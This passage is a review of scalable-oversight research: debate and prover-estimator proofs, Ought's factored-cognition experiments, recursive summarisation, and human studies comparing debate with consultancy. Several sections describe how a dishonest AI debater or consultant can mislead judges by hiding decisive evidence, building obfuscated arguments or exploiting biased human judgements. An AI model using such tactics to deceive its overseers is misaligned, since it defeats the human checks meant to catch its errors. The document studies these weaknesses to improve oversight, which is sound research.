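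A single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. If ρ is 4 and each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom. The probability is then one in 64, so about 300 debates would catch a lie 99 per cent of the time. This guarantee applies to each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee is an average across questions. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier.

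They also proved that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements to find a flaw, which is around 1,000 for the argument with 1,000 necessary steps. A protocol that needs far fewer would have to make further assumptions about human judgement.

The same obstacle exists without a second debater. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-model protocol can work for every computation that relies on a black box, such as human judgement. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check every answer. Their own single-model protocol avoids this for computations that tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers. They have another for black boxes with a certain algebraic structure, and describe it as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Nobody has shown that human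 judgement has this kind of structure.

### What the proofs assume about Bob and the judge

Besides stability, the proof assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and similar computing power, such as two copies of one model. Irving said this when a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. If Alice were much stronger, he would expect her to find arguments that Bob could not defend against. He thought letting Bob see Alice's reasoning would help keep them equal.

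Another reader raised the problem of systematic human error. If people always rate gloomy claims as improbable, for example, Alice can steer the debate towards claims on which human judgements contradict one another, because she writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue. Bob must then disagree either with the human or with his own earlier estimate, and he loses points either way. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He thought biased judgements can make the complete argument unsafe before anyone uses debate to shorten it, though some protocols might withstand some kinds of error. His example was AI-assisted safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

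### How little the judge has to read

In February 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead studied how much of a debate the judge has to read. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate about it correctly. They proved that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, this number grows at most logarithmically with the length of the question.

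The number of lookups cannot be much smaller. A judge who makes ℓ yes-or-no lookups, choosing each based on the results so far, can look in at most about 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all of a million bits, 2^ℓ must be at least a million, so ℓ must be at least about 20. Letting the judge choose lookups at random saves at most a few.

This is encouraging about how much human time debate needs, but it does not help with obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which step is false. If he does not know, the judge checks the wrong step and finds no error. They list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

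### Training models to play the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and the other as estimator. The multiple-choice questions came from QuALITY and covered passages that often run to several thousand words. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human who judges the final claim, using a majority vote over several checks.

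Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates on each claim. After every round, the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts. Reinforcement learning updated the prover after every fifth round. This schedule follows the theory, in which Bob adapts to a fixed Alice.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent throughout, even though it had access to the passage.

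Guan and Hou summarise this as agents settling on "degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or on strategies that convey no information. Their measurements fit the second description better, because the prover barely changed and so cannot have learned much about exploiting the estimator. They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through small adjustments in training, and argue that the failure is not just a matter of scale. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

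Guan and Hou found that a small model can fail at the basic tasks of dividing a claim sensibly and judging how likely its parts are to be true. They built no arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test obfuscation, and they say their results do not refute the protocol. They recommend training the estimator on a clean set of subclaims before it faces a prover, and testing for hidden flaws only once learning is stable.

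### No trial with people yet

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study of prover-estimator debate with human participants, although UK AISI asks for one in its agenda. Participants in the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues judged debates without an estimator.

A full trial would be awkward. With three subclaims, Bob has to give probabilities for eight combinations of true and false. A trained person could manage that, but the number doubles with each further subclaim. The guarantee is also about average scores, and the difference between an honest and a dishonest Alice can be so small that detecting it would take hundreds of debates.

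Testing the assumptions separately would be easier. Researchers could return to the physics questions from 2019 and ask experts for arguments that would survive an error in any one claim. They could also give judges three pieces of evidence and ask whether they are independent, a question that Brown-Cohen and Irving also raise. If experts usually succeed and judges can recognise independence, the stability requirement would rule out few honest answers. If the experts usually fail, honest answers to questions like these would lose under the new rules.

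## Can hard questions be divided into steps that people can check?

Prover-estimator debate ends with a person judging one small part of a larger claim, and iterated amplification depends on such judgements at every level. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran the main human tests of factored cognition, the idea that a hard question can be answered through enough small steps like these.

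By July 2018, Ought had tried dividing questions into subquestions only informally, with one person doing every step (Ought, 2018). Someone who writes a subquestion and then answers it already knows why it was asked, so Ought planned experiments in which different people would work on the steps in isolation.

### Dividing the work

In late 2018, 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations met online for each of seven one-hour sessions. They worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Software showed each participant one part of a problem, usually for 90 seconds, and the participant could answer it or write subquestions for others to answer.

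A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the team at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought (2018) thought the time limit had made people frantic and that limiting how much they could read and write would work better. It concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same people could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the sessions had not reached the hardest part of the problem.

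In a parallel experiment, programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes before passing the code and notes to someone new. In total, 98 players made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four. One player working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes per problem, but Ought did not test players working alone. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes of work each.

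Some players spent their whole turn reading notes. The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug was still there at the end because nobody found it in a ten-minute turn. Players did better when someone left them a self-contained task they could do without understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

### Dividing the checking

In March 2019, Ought's team switched from having people build answers piece by piece to having them check answers piece by piece. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If an expert or a model can already produce a good answer, people don't need to build it again. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. A judgement about which of two answers is better can also be used as a reward to train a model.

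In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to say what a music reviewer thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two rival answers, and a different judge with the same reading limit chose between them, asking more questions if necessary.

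More than 60 people took part, but by October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. The team had expected good strategies to emerge as people played to win, but players mostly developed tactics that suited these particular rules and reviews. Skilled participants still misread questions. In one tree of questions, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without producing an answer.

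The team had the two experts agree on one branch of each tree to explore and concede the rest, so that the trees would finish. This made the game much more like debate and left it with the same weakness to obfuscated arguments.

### A false claim about a film

The team then made the task much smaller. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, using subclaims and quotations.

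One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The case for it had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

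No judge saw the review or the complete argument.

| Participant | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | The whole review | Wrote the claim and subclaims and chose supporting quotes |
| Second expert | The whole review and the argument | Chose quotes to undermine each step |
| Judge of a subclaim | One subclaim, with quotes for and against it | Estimated how likely it was to be true |
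| Judge of the main claim | The main claim, the four subclaims and the opposing quotes | Assumed the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was |

The judges accepted the argument, but the reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history. The fourth subclaim leaves out what the excitement was about, and the other three make politics seem the obvious answer. A careful judge could have noticed the gap without reading the review. The second expert knew about the gap but could reply only with quotations from the review, none of which could show that the argument was missing a step.

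Another false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and the second expert could quote only 200 characters. One sentence in the expert's own words, saying that a member of the group had finished college, might have been enough. Ought proposed allowing such replies in future, with quotes to support them.

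### How often the judges were right

Ought collected 2,722 judgements, with at least four people judging each step of the arguments it analysed. The method accepted a claim only if the judges' combined estimate for every step was high enough. For comparison, some judges saw a claim with no evidence, and others saw one with quotes but no subclaims.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Verdicts that were right |
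|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works because the team chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the data. Under the rule in the last row, one judge's estimate below about 23 per cent was usually enough to reject the whole argument. With the same judgements and a less extreme rule, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Its accuracy was then below 60 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for calling every claim false.

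The comparison between the last two rows matters most for factored cognition, which predicts that judging gets easier as the steps get smaller. Ought could not show a difference. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the judges of main claims could read somewhat more text than the judges who saw only quotes. No judges read a complete argument with all its subclaims, so the study could not measure how much accuracy the method lost by separating the steps.

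People disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and gave most steps an average probability above 50 per cent even when the claim was false. Adding more judges reduces the disagreement but does not correct this shared tendency.

Ought hoped that deeper trees would do better, but this requires each step to become more reliable as the number of steps grows. If judges accept a valid step 90 per cent of the time, they will accept a true claim that needs five independent steps 59 per cent of the time. With 50 steps, they would have to accept each valid step about 99 per cent of the time to do equally well.

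### Judging summaries of unread books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had more success with a task that is easier to divide, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They used versions of GPT-3, which could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of these summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book.

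At every level, paid raters wrote summaries for the model to imitate or chose the better of two summaries it had produced. They compared each summary only with the text the model had been given, so they did not have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

To test the models, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, as did some human summaries. On average, the model's summaries scored much lower than people's. But models trained on the raters' choices did better than models that only imitated written summaries, so they had learned something about summarising whole books from judgements of small parts. Part of the advantage may have come from more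 training data.

The whole-book summaries scored lower than the model's work on any single level, because errors accumulated from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater at the next level would have seen the marriage proposal in the text to be summarised and had no reason to object. Wu and colleagues also worried that the method could miss themes, such as growing resentment, that develop through many details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary.

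Current models can process a whole novel at once, so the method is now mostly of historical interest for summarising books. Its results are still good evidence that dividing a task can greatly reduce the time people need to give feedback. They are weaker evidence for factored cognition, because a program divided the task by cutting up the text, and nobody had to work out which subquestions would settle a difficult problem. Wu and colleagues left open which kinds of task can be divided.

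### Bad questions or bad teams?

A disappointing result in these experiments could mean that the question does not divide into small steps, or that the participants were too slow and poorly trained to divide it. Ought acknowledged in a public question-and-answer session in 2022 that when an experiment failed, the team could not easily tell whether the method was wrong or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. It also doubted that its findings would hold in real use, because they seemed to depend heavily on assumptions about the task.

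The relay experiment provides almost no evidence that the puzzles cannot be divided, because some of the players could not have solved them alone. The SAT sessions mainly show that dividing work among people is slow. Slowness is less of a problem for iterated amplification than a high rate of wrong steps would be, because models would do most of the steps.

The film-review study is more useful because the team examined each mistake. Judges accepted nine false claims under the less extreme rule, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. In eight of the twelve cases where they rejected a true claim, the expert had made a mistake in building the argument. Training and better rules might prevent many of these errors.

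But in six of those twelve cases, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect to fit into a small tree. One reviewer conveyed that a film was good by spending a whole paragraph describing the indignities its heroine suffers, and no single sentence gave much indication of the film's quality. The same difficulty arises with the resentment that builds up over a novel, and it is the best evidence in these studies that some judgements are hard to divide into steps. Ought expected larger trees to solve this problem, but they may not if the reader has to take in the whole paragraph at once.

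A better test would give the same judges the separate steps of some arguments and the full text behind others. If they did well with the full text but badly with the steps, dividing the question would have caused the problem. If they did badly with both, they would need more training or an easier task.

Some sceptics think ordinary companies already show how difficult it is to divide hard problems among people. A designer who cannot code and an engineer who does not know what the designer wants will often make a worse product than one person with both skills, even though businesses have a strong incentive to fix this. Others reply that companies may be a poor guide, because copies of one model could all learn the same way of working together and would have no office politics.

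### From teams of people to language models

Ought ended its experiments on dividing evaluation at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, which was at first a forecasting tool. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains the change by saying that "human work is too expensive" to make good reasoning widely available. It still lists factored cognition among the "yet unproven" approaches that might be needed to take models beyond human performance.

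The team at Ought had already tested whether language models could break questions into steps. In 2019 it trained GPT-2 to do this with questions such as how many cells are in a certain tiny frog, which one can estimate by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched the human ones only 15 per cent of the time.

By 2022 Elicit had become an assistant for reading research papers, with factored cognition as a design principle. For example, Ought described checking whether a study was double-blind by asking separately whether the participants and the researchers were blinded, then asking narrower questions, down to whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. A user can inspect each step. The steps work because researchers already know what makes a study double-blind, so Elicit's usefulness does not show that people or models can find the right steps for an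 unfamiliar question.

No one appears to have repeated the film-review study with better controls. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing evaluation by expertise instead of by steps. A heart specialist may not know what disease a patient has but can often rule out a heart condition. Suppose each question has four possible answers and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If a model picks the ruled-out answer 10 per cent of the time, it is probably wrong about 30 per cent of the time. This method estimates a model's average accuracy on questions that no single expert can answer, but it does not identify most wrong answers.

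Dividing a question into steps also means that the judgements about those steps have to be combined. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that doubts about different pieces of research can be correlated, which makes it hard to combine them into an overall verdict on whether a system is safe. Rejecting an argument because of its weakest step, as in the film-review study, does not help when one shared misunderstanding makes every step look sound.

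## Does debate help a non-expert judge more than a single adviser does?

The judges in Ought's film-review study saw an argument one fragment at a time. In 2022, researchers at New York University began testing a simpler arrangement, in which a judge reads the whole case for each of two answers and picks one. They took questions from QuALITY, where most of the texts are science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. For each question they kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

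### Arguments that added nothing

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories and argue for assigned answers to questions about them. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short passages copied from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

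The 194 judges, all Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds per question, during which they could look through the story. On some questions they had only the story, and on others they also had the selected passages, with or without the arguments.

Judges did better when they saw the passages, but adding the arguments did not help. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had fooled hurried readers and seemed to careful readers the best alternative to the right answer. Judges got 68 per cent of these questions right with the story alone, 73 per cent with the passages, and 72 per cent with the passages and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, which was sensible because they knew one of the two was false.

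The writers had worked independently, so nobody had rebutted the other side's argument. Parrish and colleagues thought a second round might help, and tried one later that year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Professional writers wrote a rebuttal to each argument. The judges were the 16 best performers of the 32 people in a pilot, and they had five minutes for each judgement.

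After reading the rebuttals, these judges were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent when they had only the story and the passages. The researchers then changed the scoring to favour abstaining unless a judge was at least 75 per cent sure. Judges abstained more often, which lowered the figures to 65 per cent with the arguments and 67 per cent without them. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. The study had so few judges that it could have missed a small benefit, but judges were right slightly less often with the arguments. Poor writing doesn't obviously explain the results, since readers who checked a sample of the arguments gave them more than seven out of ten on average.

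### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues kept the type of question but no longer let the judge read the story. Nineteen people, 12 of them from the university's debating team, alternated between debating and judging. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them in verified quotations. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. There was no time limit, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score. A consultant had twice as much space, so the judge received the same amount of text per round in both conditions.

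Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to consultancy's 4. Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, but their judges learned less from it. The scoring rule rewarded accurate probabilities, and the average judge in consultancy scored worse than someone who ended the session at the outset by giving each answer a 50 per cent probability.

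The researchers read every case in which the judge was wrong. In 52 per cent of the mistaken consultancies, a dishonest consultant had kept the decisive evidence from the judge. Hiding evidence is harder in a debate because the opponent can quote it. The most common problem in the mistaken debates was that the honest debater overlooked useful evidence, which happened in 46 per cent of them. In a third of the mistaken debates, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, which gave the other side no chance to reply.

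Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in these debates. This is only weak evidence against Barnes and Christiano's worry, because a few quotations can settle most questions about a short story, and a dishonest debater has little need or opportunity to build a long chain of reasoning.

The advantage over consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. An experiment would need roughly 250 independent verdicts in each condition to reliably detect a difference of the size observed. The team also introduced consultancy in June, four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed over that time.

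When the researchers used GPT-4 as both debater and consultant, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time after its debates and 80 per cent after its consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges as a consultant, and they did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent). Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled judges 40 per cent of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore depends partly on how well the adviser lies.

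### Better model debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* describes a larger test with more capable models. For every turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. They trained 30 human judges and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. They did not select for accuracy, because a developer overseeing a superhuman system would not know which verdicts were accurate. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions over four weeks. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words, whether one adviser wrote it or two.

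Judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 78 per cent after a consultancy, so debate cut wrong verdicts by almost half. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time, but on a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain over no help is approximate. Debate brought judges who had not read the story close to the accuracy of people who can read all of it, who answer about 89 per cent of QuALITY's hard questions correctly. The researchers expected that figure to be higher for their own selection of questions, which left out ambiguous ones.

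The team had already run several smaller experiments with different questions, prompts and word limits. Debate also beat consultancy in those experiments every time the team compared the two.

The judges' mistakes followed the same pattern as in the New York study. In 74 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to draw out the key evidence. If a consultant produces no evidence against their own answer, the judge cannot tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. In 67 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had chosen its quotations badly.

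### Why the results turned positive

The later experiments differed from the 2022 ones in several ways at once. Michael and colleagues point to longer debates and to judges who could ask questions but could not read the story. Their debaters were also unusually skilled. Some of these explanations have more support than others.

Questions from the judge seem to matter least. In the 2024 experiment, judges were as accurate when they only read a finished transcript as when they could comment after each round. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Extra rounds may not matter much either, since the strongest model judges did as well after one or two as after more.

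The debaters' skill probably matters. When the 2024 team replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker models, human judges were less accurate after debates, although the questions were also different. But the writers in 2022 were professionals with a financial incentive to win, and their arguments still did not help the judges.

Debate could improve judges' accuracy much more when the story was hidden from them. Judges who could search the story were already right about 68 per cent of the time before they saw any passages or arguments. In the New York debates, where judges could not see the story, nearly all of them began with between 45 and 55 per cent confidence in each answer.

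The choice of baseline may matter even more. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has well-chosen passages. The later studies tested whether two opposed advisers help more than one, and in both conditions the quotations came with the arguments. If Parrish and colleagues had compared judges who had the story, passages and arguments with judges who had only the story, they too would have reported an improvement, from 68 to 72 per cent on the half of the questions described above. The two sets of results are compatible if judges improve mainly because of the evidence and competition ensures that they see the right evidence.

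A further test in the 2024 work supports this reading. A model acting as judge was least accurate when it saw arguments without quotations, more accurate when it saw arguments with quotations, and most accurate when it saw quotations alone. Any free text gave the dishonest side more ways to persuade the judge. The researchers kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read, and did not test quotations alone on human judges. Of the 16 human judges surveyed, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on the quotations.

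In these experiments, software marks genuine quotations, so a dishonest debater cannot pass off an invented passage as real. The 2024 paper acknowledges that without this check, the dishonest side could make up a story in which its answer is correct. Many questions that people would want to ask a superhuman system have no trusted text to quote from, which limits what the positive results can show about debate in general.

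### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is less impressive if consultancy is an unusually bad way to use an adviser. The experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, while an ordinary AI assistant chooses its own answer and is often right. The judge in consultancy also hears only one side, so comparing it with debate can't show how much of the lead comes from hearing both sides and how much comes from having them attack each other.

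Michael and colleagues defend consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model has learned to argue for falsehoods, but they acknowledge that a real model might be right more than half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy. The situation is therefore common, even if the rate of wrong answers is artificial.

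Open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, removes the artificial rate. Fabien Roger described it in a 2024 post, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites. The main human studies have all assigned the consultant's answer, but a rough calculation from the New York figures suggests what a human trial might find. Judges were right 60 per cent of the time with dishonest human consultants. Since they were right 74 per cent of the time overall, they must have been right about 88 per cent of the time with honest ones. If the adviser is right with probability p and judges behave in the same way, their accuracy will be

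0.88p + 0.60(1 − p).

Judges in open consultancy would do better than the 84 per cent they reached in debate if the adviser chose the right answer more than about 86 per cent of the time. But a judge who accepts everything such an adviser says will also be right at least 86 per cent of the time. High average accuracy in open consultancy may therefore reflect only a good adviser, and oversight is supposed to find out whether the adviser is good. Measuring how often judges reject the wrong answers an adviser has chosen would be more informative. They might reject them less often than in ordinary consultancy, because they would have good reason to trust an adviser with a strong record.

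*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that language-model judges did slightly better in open consultancy than in an open version of debate when the adviser chose the right answer, but much worse when it chose the wrong one. Which scheme is better therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong and how much harm those errors do.

Double consultancy addresses the other objection by giving the judge a separate consultancy for each answer, so that they hear both sides but no rebuttals. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), model judges were still more accurate after debate than after double consultancy, even when each side spoke only once and the two formats looked identical to the judge. Only the debaters had trained to beat an opponent, which suggests that competition during training made their arguments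 more useful. Parrish and colleagues' one-turn study was close to a double consultancy with human judges, but it did not compare this with a true debate.

### Judges with opinions about Covid-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges who already had views on the topic. Almost nobody has an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story, so they used claims about Covid-19, such as that home-made cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. They screened 650 candidates and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued both sides of the debates and acted as the consultant, with scientific sources to cite. Each session had three rounds, allowed questions, and took about 11 minutes. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

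Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. In consultancy it slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The effect of a consultant depended almost entirely on whether the consultant was right, as becomes clear when the published results are regrouped:

| Condition | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant argues for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
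| Consultant argues for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

People moved about as far towards a false claim as towards a true one. For judges to do as well with a consultant as they did after debate, the consultant in this experiment would have had to be right about 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, judges could have done equally well by always agreeing with the consultant.

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger among judges with mainstream views (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant). Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantages differed because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63 to 56 per cent and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59 to 64 per cent. A direct test of whether the effect of debate differed between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

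Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

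The 448 sessions came from 68 people, most of whom judged several claims under each scheme, so the results depend more on these particular judges than they would if each session had used a different person. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to judge the claims using personas with the same backgrounds and beliefs as the human judges. Its accuracy after debate was 78.5 per cent with a persona and 69.8 per cent without one.

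### Debates without a text to quote

In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the debaters had no hidden source or verified quotations, and judges chose between a true statement and a false one. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research but lost interest after concluding the idea was not viable. The researchers told participants not to look anything up. Each person judged only one topic, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

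Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, 38 (41.3 per cent) were right before it and 53 (57.6 per cent) were right after it. Nineteen changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancy, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39, but the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger rise than after debate.

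Starting accuracy was below 50 per cent, worse than guessing between the two statements, because of how the researchers selected people and wrote the questions. They first asked each participant a broader question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and balanced the sample so that about half held the false belief. They had written each false statement to fit that belief, so people who held it tended to pick the wrong statement.

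| Condition and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 38% | 34% |

Most of the improvement came from people who started with a false belief, though as a group they were still wrong more often than right at the end. Part of their gain may be because they had more room to improve.

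The improvement after debate was still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.028), but its size is uncertain. A simple 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from about 7 to 26 percentage points. The interval for final accuracy, about 48 to 68 per cent, includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate, but the interval ran from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The advantage was clearer when comparing changes in accuracy, at 19 points with an interval from about 2 to 36. But the consultancy group began ten points higher and included fewer people with false beliefs, so it had less room to improve.

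Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learned from a debate carried over to a related question. After a debate about supersonic policy, for example, they asked participants about an air accident in 2000. The 89 people in this condition answered correctly 58 per cent of the time, which was not distinguishable from chance.

### Several judges instead of one

After collecting the verdicts, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. The 65.3 per cent was the highest accuracy they recorded for people under any scheme.

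Much of this gain may be ordinary averaging. Individuals in the three experiments that supplied the groups were right about 59 per cent of the time after a debate. If three such people judge independently, their majority will be right about 63 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. In groups where most members held the false general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44 per cent of the time.

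Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy in two experiments. In one, 127 people talked in small groups after reading a debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other, each participant discussed the question with two language models, and the small gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Most model judges showed no comparable gain from debate. When given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. The commercial models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be persuaded to abandon correct answers.

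The researchers therefore also told the models to hold a true or a false general belief, as their human participants did. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved significantly, by seven and ten points respectively, while Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. It is hard to say what this means for oversight, because the researchers told each model to keep its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A model that stayed wrong may only have been following the first instruction.

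### How reliable the verdicts were

Barnes and colleagues wanted average accuracy above 90 per cent, but none of these studies reached it with a single human judge per verdict. The highest figures, 84 and 88 per cent, came from debates about stories hidden from the judges, in which debaters could use verified quotations. Accuracy was 70 per cent for Covid-19 claims and 58 per cent for Carro and colleagues' statements.

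Judges in the story experiments fell short of perfect accuracy partly because of the questions. Michael and colleagues' debaters thought a few of the official answers were arguable or wrong, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5 per cent. The 84 per cent result is therefore closer to the best possible score than it looks. There is no similar estimate for the lower figures.

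A developer could also discard low-confidence verdicts or combine several verdicts. In the 2024 experiment, judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after reading a finished debate were right 94 per cent of the time, and about two thirds of verdicts met that threshold. Pooling up to six verdicts and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to between 95 and 98 per cent. These are the only figures for human judges here above the target, and they may not hold for other tasks. Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88 per cent of the time when they claimed to be at least 95 per cent sure. In Carro and colleagues' study, just over a quarter of verdicts met a confidence threshold of 85 out of 100, and a quarter of those were wrong.

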